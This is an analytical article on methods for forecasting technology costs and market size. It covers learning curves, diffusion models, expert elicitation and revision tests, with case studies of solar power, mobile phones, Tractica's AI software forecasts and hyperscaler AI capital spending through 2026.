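The gap has narrowed since. Baumgärtner and Farmer compared their own forecasts with about 570 newer projections for 2040 from 13 models, and 85% of the solar cost projections were still above their median. Much of the remaining gap arose because many models started from an outdated solar cost. With the starting cost corrected, most projections agreed with theirs. Several still showed less solar capacity in 2040 than the world has now.

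Extrapolating trends worked less well for quantity than for cost. In 2015 Farmer and Lafond noted that solar energy had grown by 42.5% a year for three decades and would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027 if that rate continued. They offered this as an illustration, without error estimates, alongside an IEA scenario in which solar panels generated 16% of electricity in 2050. Their trend implies about 8% of world energy in 2024. Solar panels produced about 7% of the world's electricity that year, which is about 3% of energy by the same accounting, so the trend was nearly three times too high. The IEA scenario looks far too low, since solar power's share of electricity rose almost halfway to the 2050 level in about ten years.

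Forecasts that assume constant growth must eventually fail. Baumgärtner and Farmer calculate that at current growth rates, solar and wind power would supply all the world's useful energy by about 2036, so growth must slow before then.

### Asking experts

Expert elicitation is a structured way of collecting opinions. Each expert gives a range of possible costs with probabilities attached, and the researcher combines them, often by a simple average:

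P(x) = (P₁(x) + P₂(x) + … + Pₙ(x)) ÷ n

Pᵢ(x) is the probability that expert i gives to a cost of x or less, and n is the number of experts.

Meng, Way and colleagues (2021), in *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, compared expert forecasts with Moore-type trends and Wright's law for six energy technologies. They checked forecasts from various past years against actual costs in 2019. The models' central forecasts were closer, and the actual cost fell within their ranges more often. Both approaches underestimated progress for almost every technology. For 2030, the experts generally gave narrower ranges than the models, which is worrying given their weaker record.

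Battery price forecasts lagged in a similar way. *Using learning curves to guide the energy transition* cites a database of 1,100 expert forecasts for electric trucks that put battery packs at around $100 per kilowatt-hour in 2050. Pack prices reached that level in 2024. The article instead recommends a learning curve in which costs fall 28% with each doubling of cumulative production, and reports that it fits past prices almost perfectly. However, a good fit to past prices is weaker evidence than a backtest.

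Expert forecasts are sometimes too optimistic rather than too cautious. Farmer and Lafond mention that forecasts of the cost of American nuclear power were too low by about a factor of three for several decades. Both errors may occur because experts stay near what their colleagues consider reasonable. Gambhir, an energy researcher, told Quartz that experts "risk getting laughed out of the room" if they forecast an 80% fall in costs in ten years, although the cost of solar power had already fallen that fast. Reputational herding, which seems to affect financial analysts, would produce this behaviour.

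Elicitation's great advantage is that it needs no historical data. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change*, a climate research centre's summary of the study by Meng and colleagues, points out that experts are often the only source of information on an emerging technology. Models assume that the past rate of change will continue, but a new product has no past rate.

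### Diffusion curves and the moment of take-off

Cost is only half of a market-size forecast. The usual tool for the number of buyers is a model that the marketing professor Frank Bass published in 1969:

n(t) = (p + q × N(t) ÷ K) × (K − N(t))

Here n is the number of new buyers in year t, N is the number so far and K is the ceiling. The coefficient p is the chance that someone buys without influence from earlier buyers, and q measures that influence. If p is zero, the Bass model becomes the logistic curve.

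The ceiling has the largest effect on the size of the market, but it is hard to estimate from early data. When p is small, the number of buyers grows at a rate of about q × (1 − N ÷ K). With 5 million buyers so far, a ceiling of 100 million gives growth of 0.95q, and a ceiling of 200 million gives 0.975q. Ordinary year-to-year noise is much larger than that difference, so two forecasters could fit the same data equally well and disagree by a factor of two about the final size of the market.

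The estimate improves once yearly sales have peaked, but by then the forecast is much less useful. With typical values from older products, about 0.03 for p and 0.38 for q, sales peak when 46% of eventual buyers have bought. Van den Bulte and Lilien showed in 1997 that fitted ceilings also tend to be close to the number of buyers already observed, so a forecaster who lets the software choose the ceiling will often conclude that growth is nearly over. *Probabilities of reaching required diffusion of granular energy technologies in European countries*, which covers products such as heat pumps and electric cars, likewise finds projections most uncertain early in adoption, when there is little data.

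Smooth curves also leave out the take-off, the year in which sales jump after a period of slow trade. Golder and Tellis's *Will It Ever Fly?* (1997) found that most of the household products it studied had a distinct take-off. For 16 products launched after the Second World War, it came on average six years after launch, when 1.7% of the potential market had bought and the price had fallen to 63% of its original level. Many products took off at prices near $1,000, $500 or $100. The $1,000 price matches the rule of thumb that Tandy's John Roach applied to phones in 1984.

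They modelled take-off as a hazard, the chance that a product which has not yet taken off does so this year:

h(t) = h₀(t) × e^(βx)

The baseline h₀ depends on time since launch, x stands for factors such as price and market penetration, and β is the weight of each factor. The model predicted the year of take-off with an average error of 1.9 years at launch and 1.2 years when predicting one year ahead. These predictions are useful for timing, but the sample consisted of products that did take off. A forecaster looking at handheld computers in 1992 would have needed to know the probability that they would never take off.

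### Analogies with earlier products

If a new product has too little data for a curve of its own, a forecaster can borrow one:

N_new(t) = K_new × F_old(t)

F_old(t) is the share of its ceiling that an older product had reached t years after launch. The weak point is the choice of older product, since a forecaster can find one to support almost any forecast.

Sievert and colleagues devised a more disciplined version for costs in *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies*. Experts rate how complex a technology's design is and how much each installation needs customising, rather than forecasting costs. The researchers then look up how fast costs fell for past technologies with similar ratings. When they tried this on solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, which uses mirrors to collect heat, the projected ranges overlapped actual costs by 83% to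 100%. Three cases are few, and the experts presumably knew how they had turned out, which may have biased their ratings. Even so, experts can probably judge a technology's complexity better than its future price.

### Mobile phones, forecast from 1993

American mobile phone data allow a direct comparison of these methods. In June 1993 the Cellular Telecommunications Industry Association counted 13.1 million subscribers, up 47% from 8.9 million a year earlier. RCR Wireless also gives 13 million for the industry's first decade. Each method's forecast can be compared with the association's count of 109 million in December 2000.

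The simplest forecast assumes constant growth. At 47% a year, 13.1 million grows to 194 million in the seven years to June 2000, when the association counted 97 million. The forecast for that December is 235 million, also about twice the actual number.

A logistic curve needs a ceiling, and a forecaster in 1993 could have defended several. If the analysts' highest figure for the top markets, 19% of people, held for the whole country, the ceiling would be about 50 million. One phone per household would be about 100 million, and one per adult about 190 million. Given a ceiling, the counts for 1992 and 1993 determine the rest of the curve, because the ratio N ÷ (K − N), where N is the number of subscribers and K is the ceiling, grows by the same factor every year. With a ceiling of 100 million, the ratio was 0.098 in June 1992 and 0.150 in June 1993, a factor of 1.54. By December 2000, seven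 and a half years later, the ratio would be 0.150 × 1.54^7.5, or 3.83, which gives 79 million subscribers.

A forecast by analogy depends on which earlier product the analyst chooses. Sheth and Sisodia report that videotape recorders and mobile phones both took nine years to reach 10 million customers, which makes the recorder a good candidate. About three quarters of American homes had a recorder after it had been on sale for 17 years. Mobile phones had been on sale that long in 2000, when there were 105 million households, so the same share gives 79 million subscribers. But Sheth and Sisodia also list the ordinary telephone, which took 38 years to reach 10 million customers and added fewer than 5 million in the next eight years. An analyst who chose that comparison would have expected under 15 million mobile subscribers in 2000.

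| Forecast for December 2000 | Subscribers | Outcome ÷ forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Constant growth of 47% a year | 235m | 0.5 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 190m | 116m | 0.9 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 100m | 79m | 1.4 |
| Analogy with videotape recorders | 79m | 1.4 |
| Logistic curve, ceiling 50m | 47m | 2.3 |
| Constant increase of 4.2m a year | 44m | 2.5 |
| Analysts in 1993, extended | 35m | 3.1 |
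| Porter, 1984 | 2m | 55 |
| Study for AT&T, about 1980 | 0.9m | 121 |

The two oldest forecasts had little or no sales data behind them, so comparing them with the rest is a little unfair. The 1993 analysts did have sales data, but their forecast of 25 million subscribers for 1997 implied growth of only 12% a year, which the table extends to 2000. Even a straight line, which adds the same number of subscribers every year, would have given 32 million for 1997. Sheth and Sisodia, writing in about 1994, reported estimates of 30% to 35% growth for that year, but the market grew by 51% by the association's count.

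The curve with a ceiling of 190 million did best, but nothing in the 1993 data was a reason to choose it. For June 1994 the three curves give 18.3, 18.8 and 19.0 million, a spread of only 4%, although their forecasts for 2000 differ by a factor of 2.5. The association counted 19.3 million. A year later the curves give 24.3, 26.3 and 27.2 million, against an actual 28.2 million. By then the lowest ceiling was clearly wrong, but a forecaster could still not have identified the right one. All three ceilings were too low, since the country had 266 million subscribers in 2008.

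A method can also look good by luck. Sheth and Sisodia put 1992 growth at 32%, while the association's counts imply 46%. Extending the 32% rate from June 1993 would have produced a forecast of 105 million for December 2000, closer than any method in the table, because growth happened to average 33% over the whole period.

One backtest of a famous success isn't enough to rank methods in general. Assuming constant growth would have overshot by a factor of two for mobile, and INPUT's 1985 forecast of 50% yearly growth for AI overshot by about the same factor in a market that fell short of expectations. For internet traffic, extending the burst of growth in 1995 and 1996 gave numbers a thousand times too high. The mobile result supports the narrower conclusion that published forecasts in 1993 were worse than almost anything a careful person could have calculated from the industry's own counts.

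### Ranges and scenarios

Since the ceiling can't be known early, the three curves are more useful as a set than any one is alone. Scenario planning does this deliberately. The forecaster writes down several different futures and, if a single figure is needed, weights them by probability:

Expected value = p₁F₁ + p₂F₂ + … + pₙFₙ

Fᵢ is the forecast in scenario i and pᵢ is its probability. Weighting the three mobile curves equally gives 81 million, 26% below the outcome. The range of 47 to 116 million contains the outcome, but only because it includes a ceiling that analysts in 1993 would probably have rejected.

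Many scenarios can still cover a narrow range. All 2,905 solar projections for 2010 to 2020 missed in the same direction because the forecasters used the same caps and floors. In the newer set that Baumgärtner and Farmer examined, no model put solar costs in the lowest 15% of the range they considered possible. A range based on past forecasting errors, like the one Farmer and Lafond built for solar modules, avoids this problem because it does not depend on what the forecaster finds believable.

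For disruptive technologies, a National Academies committee instead recommended adding wild cards, which are unlikely developments with large effects, and continually updating the forecast. It thought methods that assume steady progress or seek expert consensus were unsuitable, because a technology is often disruptive when few experts expected it. The committee's approach is sensible but hard to backtest, because in any long list of unlikely events, one will look like a good forecast in hindsight.

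### What a falling cost can show

A cost trend can date a threshold. If a product's price is falling by a steady percentage, the time it needs to reach a target is:

Years = ln(price now ÷ target price) ÷ yearly fall in the logarithm of the price

Farmer and Lafond considered a case in which solar modules started at three times the price of a rival that was not getting cheaper. If the modules' log price fell by 0.10 a year, they would catch up in ln(3) ÷ 0.10, or 11 years. The same method can be applied to portable phones, whose price, helped by subsidies, fell from about $4,000 to under $100 in a decade, or roughly 31% a year. At that rate, the price drops below $1,000 in about four years and below $500 in under six. A forecaster who watched prices would have had several years' warning that ordinary families could soon afford a portable phone.

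A technology can cross a threshold of cost or quality and still not win over buyers. In *Demystifying Disruption* (2010), Sood and Tellis tracked 36 technologies in seven markets, including lighting, computer monitors and data storage. Most improved irregularly, with long flat periods, and few followed an S-curve. Gas-discharge lamps did not improve for almost 20 years, lost their lead to a rival, and then regained it with one large improvement. Incandescent bulbs kept outselling lamps that performed better. Sood and Tellis's model for predicting disruption did well on held-out cases, but it estimates the odds for technologies already on the market.

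In Farmer and Lafond's data, the cost of hard-disk storage fell by about 44% a year. With a trend like that, Hewlett-Packard could have estimated in 1991 when a tiny drive like its Kittyhawk would be cheap enough for a pocket-sized product. HP would still have had to guess which product would use the drive, and its actual guess was wrong.

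## Checks that can be run on a published forecast

Backtests need long runs of data, but most people who rely on a forecast have only a press release and perhaps an older one from the same firm. They can still look for several warning signs, such as repeated revisions of the same figure in the same direction, which economists have studied closely.

### When revisions keep going the same way

Nordhaus (1987), in *Forecasting Efficiency*, called a forecast efficient if it contains all the information available at the time. Suppose a forecaster publishes F(t) in year t as the expected size of a market in some fixed later year, and revises it to F(t+1) a year later. If the forecast was efficient, only news can change it, and nobody can know in advance whether the news will be good or bad:

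E[F(t+1) − F(t), given everything known in year t] = 0

Analysts already know their past revisions when they publish a forecast, so those revisions should not help to predict the next one. An analyst who puts the cargo-bike market at $360 million, but is fairly sure of raising the figure to $450 million next year, should publish $450 million now.

In a 1985 working paper, Nordhaus recommended following successive forecasts of one event, whereas most earlier studies had followed forecasts of different events. Readers of market-size forecasts can run this test without waiting for the target year. When Nordhaus tested forecasts of the economy, energy use and oil prices, successive revisions tended to go in the same direction in 50 of 51 tests. Nordhaus and Durlauf (1984), in *Empirical Tests of the Rationality of Economic Forecasters*, concluded that forecasters absorb news slowly, and that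 the pattern fits people who dislike making large, sudden changes.

A reader with only a few forecasts can count how many revisions went up and how many went down. If up and down are equally likely, the chance that five revisions all go up is 1 in 32, and the chance that all five go the same way, up or down, is 1 in 16. Gartner's forecasts of public cloud spending in 2020 show no such run, because Gartner expected $266.4 billion (Gartner, 2019), then cut the figure and later raised it.

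Revisions to an efficient forecast have to average zero, but they don't have to go up as often as down. Suppose a market will reach $100 billion in five years unless a rival product wipes it out, which has a 10% chance of happening each year. The efficient forecast today is $100 billion × 0.9⁵, or $59 billion. Each year the market survives, the forecast rises, to $66 billion, $73 billion, $81 billion, $90 billion and finally $100 billion. There is a 59% chance of seeing all five increases, even though the forecaster has made no mistake. A run of increases is therefore weaker evidence of forecaster error when the market could easily have been wiped out.

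An increase also doesn't always mean that the forecast is still too low. Bordalo, Gennaioli and colleagues (2017), in *Over-reaction in Macroeconomic Expectations*, compared revisions with later errors in 22 sets of forecasts of the economy and interest rates. When the average forecast rose, the outcome was usually higher still, but when a single forecaster raised their number, the outcome was usually below it. They attribute this to each forecaster overreacting to their own news while not seeing everyone else's.

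Suppose five forecasters each learn a different piece of good news, and each piece justifies raising a forecast by $10 billion. Each raises it by $15 billion, in line with the overreaction of about 50% that Bordalo and colleagues estimate. The average rises by $15 billion, but someone who knew all five pieces would have raised it by $50 billion. So a reader might expect more increases after the whole industry's forecasts have risen, but suspect overreaction when one firm's forecast leaps, as Gartner's did for Windows Phone.

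These forecasts looked only about a year ahead. Bordalo and colleagues also cite research on forecasts of companies' long-term earnings growth, which are closer to a five-year market forecast. In that research, even increases in the average forecast tend to be followed by disappointments.

### Tractica's six forecasts for 2025

Between August 2016 and January 2020, the research firm Tractica published six forecasts of AI software revenue in 2025, each higher than the one before. The first was *Artificial Intelligence Revenue to Reach $36.8B by 2025* (2016), and the last was *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $126.0 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue*. The last row below comes from Omdia, a larger research firm that had absorbed Tractica.

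| Published | Base year | Base-year revenue | Forecast for 2025 | Growth multiple | Growth a year | Uses of AI counted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | 2016 | $0.64bn | $36.8bn | 57 | 57% | 191 |
| May 2017 | 2016 | $1.4bn | $59.8bn | 43 | 52% | 154 |
| December 2017 | 2016 | $3.2bn | $89.8bn | 28 | 45% | 266 |
| Third quarter of 2018 | 2018 | $8.1bn | $105.8bn | 13 | 44% | 294 |
| April 2019 | 2018 | $9.5bn | $118.6bn | 12 | 43% | 315 |
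| January 2020 | 2018 | $10.1bn | $126.0bn | 12 | 43% | 333 |
| July 2020 (Omdia) | 2019 | $16.4bn | $98.8bn | 6 | 35% | 340 |

Tractica's five increases came from higher estimates of the existing AI market, not from expecting faster growth. It never raised its growth rate. Between the first and third forecasts, its estimate of 2016 revenue rose fivefold while its growth multiple halved, from 57 to 28. If it had kept the original multiple, the third forecast would have been $183 billion. In the last revision, the base year and the forecast both rose by 6%.

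In *Artificial Intelligence Software Revenue to Reach 59.8 Billion Worldwide by 2025*, Tractica attributed the first increase to faster change than it had anticipated. That explanation is hard to reconcile with a lower growth rate. *Artificial Intelligence Software Market to Reach $105.8 Billion in Annual Worldwide Revenue* gives a more plausible reason for the 2018 forecast, that Tractica had added new uses of AI to its list. In April 2019 Tractica again cited new uses, 21 of them, along with faster adoption. If the list keeps growing, each report measures a slightly larger market, so the revisions don't all apply to the same quantity. The list can't explain everything, though, since it got shorter in May 2017 while the estimate for 2016 more than doubled. The first forecast was also for "AI revenue" and the later ones were for AI software, so the first revision may compare two different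 things. Leaving out the first revision makes the odds 1 in 16.

After five increases, Omdia's *Global AI Software Market Set to Rise Sixfold* (2020) cut the forecast by 22%, to $98.8 billion, and blamed the pandemic. Even so, the estimate for the base year, 2019, seems to have gone up. Growth of 43% from Tractica's $10.1 billion would have given $14.5 billion, but Omdia's figure was $16.4 billion.

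Whether Tractica's last forecast of $126 billion was too low depends on what the market includes. In May, Gartner (2026) put 2025 AI software spending at $282.9 billion, 2.2 times the forecast. In July, Gartner (2026) put spending on AI platforms and models alone at $39.3 billion, less than a third of the forecast.

Anyone running the revision test should check whether the publisher has changed what it counts as part of the market, and should keep copies of each forecast. Forrester's *AI Software Spend Will Double From 2021 To 2025, Reaching $64 Billion* looks like a large increase on its earlier forecast of $37 billion for 2025. But the new figure covers custom software as well as off-the-shelf products, while the old one left out AI that companies built for themselves. IDC (2023) forecast AI software revenue in an October 2023 press release and later replaced some of the figures. It added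 a note admitting the change, but the note does not give the old numbers.

### Signs within a single forecast

Growth must slow eventually, but a forecaster who expects it to slow immediately should give a reason. One workable rule is to object when the forecast growth rate falls by more than half within two years of the last actual figure without an explanation.

In 2015 the IEA's main scenario projected that the world would add 144 gigawatts (GW) of renewable power a year until 2040, compared with the 130 GW added in 2014. pv magazine's *IEA talks Energy Transition, but still low-balls future growth* (2015) criticized the IEA for not explaining this plateau. Solar additions alone exceeded 600 GW in 2025, according to PV Tech's *Global solar PV additions exceed 600GW in 2025, says IEA*. In *A quick investigation of solar PV projections*, the energy researcher Jonathan Koomey noticed that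 every year the IEA raised its starting point to match the latest data and then drew another flat line.

A forecast of flat annual solar installations also contradicts the learning curve. Adding 100 GW a year for twenty years to the roughly 500 GW installed worldwide in 2018 would bring the total to 2,500 GW, or 2.3 doublings. Koomey estimates that costs fall 20% to 25% per doubling, so panels would become 40% to 49% cheaper while annual sales stayed flat. Koomey suspected that the model contained arbitrary limits on renewable power. The IEA's methods worked better for established quantities. A study of every outlook from 1993 to 2022 found its projections of total energy demand largely accurate.

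The IEA has since explained a slowdown in a way that readers can check. In 2025, its *Renewable electricity* cut expected additions for 2025 to 2030 by 5% and gave reasons country by country, including an early end to American tax credits, which helped to cut the US forecast by almost half. Stated reasons can still be wrong, as Forrester's argument about falling cloud prices was.

**A market defined by the old product.** In June 2014 the finance professor Aswath Damodaran valued Uber at $5.9 billion, about a third of what investors thought it was worth. He assumed that Uber could win at most 10% of the world's $100 billion market for taxis and car services. Bill Gurley, an Uber investor and board member, replied in *How to Miss by a Mile* (Above the Crowd, 2014) that a better and cheaper service would attract people who did not use taxis. Some people already used Uber instead of renting a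 car, or to send their children to events. Gurley thought Damodaran's figure might be 25 times too low.

Damodaran (2014) treated the disagreement as a choice between two stories about what Uber was. He later conceded, in *Up Up and Away Crowd Valuation of Uber* (2014), that Gurley knew the company far better than he did. Uber's customers spent about $83 billion on rides in 2024, which is about eight times Damodaran's limit of $10 billion and a third of the $250 billion that Gurley's multiple would give.

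Gurley had money at stake, but he also had some good evidence. Before Uber, people in San Francisco spent about $120 million a year on taxis and limousines. By 2014, Uber's chief executive said its revenue there was several times that. If a new product already outsells the old one in one city, a forecaster should not cap its sales elsewhere at the size of the old market. Gurley also suggested asking regular users how much they spend now compared with what they used to spend on taxis.

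**Prices held fixed.** Dividing forecast revenue by forecast units gives the average price the forecaster has assumed. If a cargo-bike forecast shows sales of $360 million and 60,000 bikes in 2030, the implied price is $6,000. If bikes cost $6,000 today and have been getting cheaper, the forecaster has probably ignored that trend and the buyers that lower prices would bring in. This check misses changes in how companies charge. The Los Angeles Times article *An evolution from talk to text* dates the surge in mobile phone use to about 1998, when AT&T began to count local, long-distance and roaming calls against one monthly allowance.

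**A ceiling set by present buyers.** A forecasting model's estimate of the ceiling, the eventual number of buyers, tends to rise with the number of buyers so far. In *Bias and systematic change in the parameter estimates of macro-level diffusion models*, Van Den Bulte and Lilien tracked this estimate for twelve products as new data arrived. On average, each 10% rise in the number of buyers raised the estimated ceiling by about 5%, though the true ceiling need not have moved. In simulations of typical marketing data, the method could underestimate the ceiling by 20%. A reader can compare the ceilings in two editions of a forecast. If the later one is higher and the only change is another year of sales data, the estimate is probably just rising with the number of buyers so far.

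**An unstable base year.** Any error in the base year carries through to the forecast in full. In September 2025, Gartner (2025) put that year's spending on AI services at $282.6 billion. In January, Gartner (2026) put 2025 spending at $439.4 billion, 56% more, though it may have moved some spending between categories. Estimates from rival firms can differ as much. Gartner (2021) estimated AI software revenue in 2021 at $51.5 billion, and Forrester put it at $33 billion. If two estimates of the same year differ by more than a quarter, which is a sensible threshold, the reader should doubt the forecast, but the gap alone doesn't show whether it is too high or too low.

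**A single figure with no range** does not show how uncertain the forecaster is. *Artificial Intelligence Software Market Forecasts 2020* (Dunay, 2020) gave Omdia's clients four scenarios, but the press release quoted only the moderate one.

The spread among rival forecasts is a poor substitute for a range of possible outcomes. In 1995 the ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, collected five forecasts of the number of mobile phone subscribers worldwide in 2000. They ran from Motorola's 200 million to Ericsson's 350 million. The actual number was about 740 million, more than twice the highest forecast, even though Ericsson had every reason to hope for a large market. In *A finger in the airwaves?*, Tim Kelly of the ITU complained that equipment suppliers, network operators and consultancies had all consistently guessed too low.

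**Supply commitments that contradict the forecast.** Companies that build factories or buy licences are betting on a market size, which can be compared with the forecast. If makers are building plants for 300,000 cargo bikes a year and the forecast is for sales of 60,000, either the makers or the forecaster must be badly wrong. In 1989, McCaw's company paid $350 per resident for mobile phone licences. If only 2% of residents had ever subscribed, that would have come to $17,500 per subscriber, or more than seven years of average bills at 1985 prices, so McCaw must have expected far more subscribers.

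S&P Global (2025) projected that generative AI software would bring in $103 billion of revenue in 2029, and noted that this seemed inconsistent with studies suggesting that planned computing capacity would need trillions of dollars a year to pay for it. The revenue forecast may be too low, or the building plans may be too large, as the fibre companies' plans were.

### How the checks would have scored

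The table below applies all eight checks to five cases that turned out badly. The online trade forecast is Gartner's from 2000, the expert systems forecast is INPUT's from 1985, and the boom that did not arrive on time refers to Ericsson and Cisco's forecast of 50 billion connected devices by 2020. "Low" means the check would have warned that the forecast was too low. "Yes" means it would have given a warning without showing whether the forecast was too high or too low, "no" means no warning, and a question mark means too little information is public to tell.

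| Check | Mobile phones (too low) | Cloud infrastructure (too low) | Online trade (too high) | Expert systems (too high) | Connected devices (too high) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Revisions in one direction | low | low | ? | ? | ? |
| Unexplained fade | low | no | no | no | ? |
| Old product's boundary | low | no | low | no | no |
| Prices held fixed | low | no | no | no | ? |
| Ceiling near present buyers | low | low | no | no | no |
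| Unstable base year | no | yes | no | yes | ? |
| No range | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Contradictory supply | low | ? | no | no | ? |

Eight of the nine "low" warnings were correct, but six of those came from mobile phones. The scoring for mobile phones is generous, because a warning counts if the check would have caught any of several forecasts between 1980 and 1998. For example, the fixed-price assumption comes from Leinster in 1984, but the unexplained fade in growth, from 46% to 12%, comes from analysts in 1993. Without mobile phones, only three "low" warnings remain, and one of them is false.

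This check gives a false alarm for online trade. Gartner based its $7.29 trillion forecast on 7% of all existing sales, so a reader who distrusted limits based on the old market would have expected a higher figure.

More false alarms appear among forecasts that did well. *Disk/Trend* interviewed leading customers about every new disk drive, so the boundary check would have warned about all five forecasts, including the two that came within 8%. The 2016 AI forecast from IDC came within 7% of IDC's own later estimate, but its base-year figure was nearly $8 billion, while Tractica's was $0.64 billion. Hardware and services account for part of that gap, but a cautious reader would have rejected the forecast. With Tractica's broken streak, that makes five false alarms, not counting the check for a missing range, which almost every press release would fail.

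The revision test also tends to reveal errors late. By the time Forrester had raised its cloud forecast twice, its forecast of the total was nearly right, and only its forecast for platforms and infrastructure was still far too low.

None of the checks identified a forecast as too high, although three of the five forecasts were. This is partly by design, since four of the checks can only detect a forecast that is too low. According to ClickZ's *B2B E-Commerce*, Gartner's 2000 forecast had online trade growing 85%, from $3.95 trillion in 2003 to $7.29 trillion in 2004. That was up from 81% the year before, when growth in a market that large should be slowing. A check for late, unexplained acceleration would have flagged this forecast, but it would be based on a forecast already known to be wrong. The other eight checks have the same weakness, because they were chosen after the fact from a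 handful of failures and then scored largely on those same failures.

The choice of cases is also skewed. Mallinson, in *Long-term forecasting for mobile broadband with HSPA and LTE*, recalls that equipment vendors repeatedly criticised forecasters for underestimating cellular phones, while many of the same forecasters overestimated DECT and CT-2, two digital cordless phone standards, by orders of magnitude. People had mostly forgotten the cordless forecasts by the time they proved wrong. A reader who learned from cellular phones that wireless forecasts are too low could also have been misled about mobile data, where Mehta and Musey, in *Overestimating Wireless Demand*, argue that forecasts were biased upward.

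Nobody seems to have run a fair test, which would mean writing down the rules in advance, applying them to every forecast that several firms publish in one year, and scoring the results five years later.

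## AI market forecasts since 2023 and what the checks say about them

Analysts forecast what AI will cost to build as well as what it will earn. The cost figure they quote most is the yearly capital expenditure (capex) of the hyperscalers, companies such as Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Meta that run very large cloud data centres. Capex is spending on long-lived assets, in this case mostly chips and the buildings that house them. It is useful for testing forecasts because the companies report it every quarter, so the base-year figure is known.

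### Three low estimates in a row

At the start of both 2024 and 2025, the consensus estimate (the average of financial analysts' published forecasts) implied that hyperscaler capex would grow by roughly 20% that year, according to Goldman Sachs' *Why AI Companies May Invest More than $500 Billion in 2026* (2025). Growth exceeded 50% both times. A chart from the fund manager Vanguard puts spending at $154 billion in 2023, $241 billion in 2024, $416 billion in 2025 and an expected $777 billion in 2026. The last column below shows how far spending exceeded what the consensus had implied.

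| Year | Growth implied by the consensus beforehand | Actual growth | Excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | about 20% | 56% | 30% |
| 2025 | about 20% | 73% | 44% |
| 2026 | 27% | 87% (expected) | 47% |

These forecasts look only one year ahead and cover a handful of companies that tell investors their plans, yet the excess in 2025 and 2026 is larger than the yearly excess in any of the mobile phone forecasts. The misses also grew. Analysts raised their dollar figures every year, but each time they assumed growth was about to slow to between 20% and a little over 25%.

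The 2026 estimate rose from $465 billion, before the companies reported their results in autumn 2025, to $527 billion by December. Fitzgerald (2026), in *Follow the CAPEX*, adds up the companies' own guidance for the year. In June, the Danish business weekly Økonomisk Ugebrev quoted a Goldman note whose growth rates imply a consensus of about $754 billion for 2026. In August, Goldman Sachs' *Global AI Investment Is Forecast to Exceed $1 Trillion in 2026* (2026) put the figure at $794 billion.

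| Date | Estimate of 2026 capex | What it is |
|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2025 | $465bn | Consensus |
| December 2025 | $527bn | Consensus |
| January 2026 | $640bn or more | Guidance from Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft |
| June 2026 | about $754bn | Consensus |
| July 2026 | $720–745bn | Guidance from the same four |
| August 2026 | $794bn | Consensus |
| October 2026 | $720–740bn | Guidance from the same four |

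The biggest jump came when the companies published their plans for the year. Four of them together planned to spend at least $113 billion more than analysts had forecast for the whole group a month earlier. This fits the idea that bank analysts start from company guidance and stay close to the trend when they have none. S&P Global (2026) reported in March that Alphabet, Amazon and Microsoft alone planned to spend $495 billion, 61% more than in 2025.

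In October, Microsoft made the first small cut, lowering its plan by $5 billion because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Meta raised the bottom of its range by the same amount. The four companies spent more than $515 billion in the first nine months of 2026, including $210 billion in the third quarter. They need only repeat that quarter's spending to reach their guidance, so the 2026 figure is now nearly a result rather than a forecast.

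Goldman's strategists did better than the consensus on the amount of AI spending but not on its growth. In January they said that spending would exceed consensus estimates in 2026 and that its growth would begin to slow, according to Fortune (2026). Capex grew by about 70% in 2025 and faster in 2026.

### What forecasters expected in 2023 and 2024

*In 2023-2024 We Weren't Bullish Enough* (Bajarin, 2026), from the research firm Creative Strategies, reviews a range of forecasts from the first two years after ChatGPT. Unlike many such reviews, it separates actual outcomes, which can prove an old forecast wrong, from newer forecasts, which only show that expectations have changed. The table also keeps them separate.

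| Forecast | Figure | Compared with | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcomes** | | | |
| All chip sales in 2024 | $645bn | $630.5bn | 0.98 |
| All chip sales in 2025 | $718bn | $795.6bn | 1.11 |
| Memory chip sales in 2024 | $130bn | $165bn | 1.27 |
| **Newer forecasts** | | | |
| Memory chip sales in 2026 | $214bn | $550–570bn | about 2.6 |
| Data-centre capex in 2027 | $500bn | $1,180bn | 2.4 |
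| Advanced packaging capacity in 2025 (wafers a month) | 25,000–30,000 | over 80,000 | about 3 |

The outcomes differ from the original forecasts much less than the newer forecasts do. Someone who read only the bottom half of the table would think that forecasters had missed by a factor of two or three across the board. Some of those rows will probably still turn out to be large misses. In nine months of 2026, four American companies have already spent more than the May 2024 data-centre forecast for the whole world, though part of their spending goes on other things, such as Amazon's warehouses.

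The forecast for AI computing chips falls between the two groups. In June 2023 an unnamed research firm put this market at $43 billion for that year and $125 billion for 2027. Nvidia, the largest maker of AI chips, reported $75.2 billion of data-centre revenue in a single quarter of 2026, which is 60% of the forecast for the entire market in all of 2027. This comparison overstates the miss because Nvidia's figure includes networking equipment and complete systems. But the forecast implied about $96 billion for 2026, and Nvidia's data-centre revenue was running at $300 billion a year. Even if a third of that revenue fell outside the forecaster's definition, the market was more than twice the forecast size, a gap equivalent to about 28% a year compounded since 2023.

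Bajarin attributes the miss to where forecasters drew the market's boundary. A March 2023 forecast estimated how many large models developers would build over the next one or two years (40 to 60) and how many chips each would need. Running models for customers (inference) also takes chips, but forecasters made little allowance for its volume. Agents then increased the computing used per customer, because they work through long tasks and call the model many times.

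The forecast of total chip sales was within 2.3% for 2024, and Bajarin says public cloud spending was also roughly in line with its forecast. As with Forrester's cloud forecast, an accurate total hid large errors in its parts, because a growing share of the money went to AI systems.

Adoption, by contrast, fell short of expectations. In one survey, technology chiefs expected nearly universal use of AI by the end of 2024. In a 2024 survey of IT staff, 52% had at least one use of AI running, but only 10% had it in production at scale. Later surveys of chief information officers put production at 30% for 2024 and 39% for 2025. The threefold difference between the two estimates for 2024 shows how unsettled the measure is. Bajarin thinks forecasters confused companies that have one AI tool with companies that have reorganised their work around AI. Research on purchase intentions would also predict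 this kind of shortfall when executives are asked about a new category of product.

One 2023 forecast, which put spending on generative AI software at around $150 billion within three years, may have been about right. Creative Strategies now estimates $175 billion to $200 billion for 2026, but that includes services and the computing to run the models. Spending on software alone could be lower than the forecast.

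Bajarin does not name most of the forecasters in this review, so readers cannot look up most of the original forecasts. He also does not explain how his firm, Creative Strategies, chose the rows. The firm sells research on the AI boom, and its customers in the chip industry would like to hear its closing suggestion that forecasters might still not be bullish enough.

### Revenue at the AI companies

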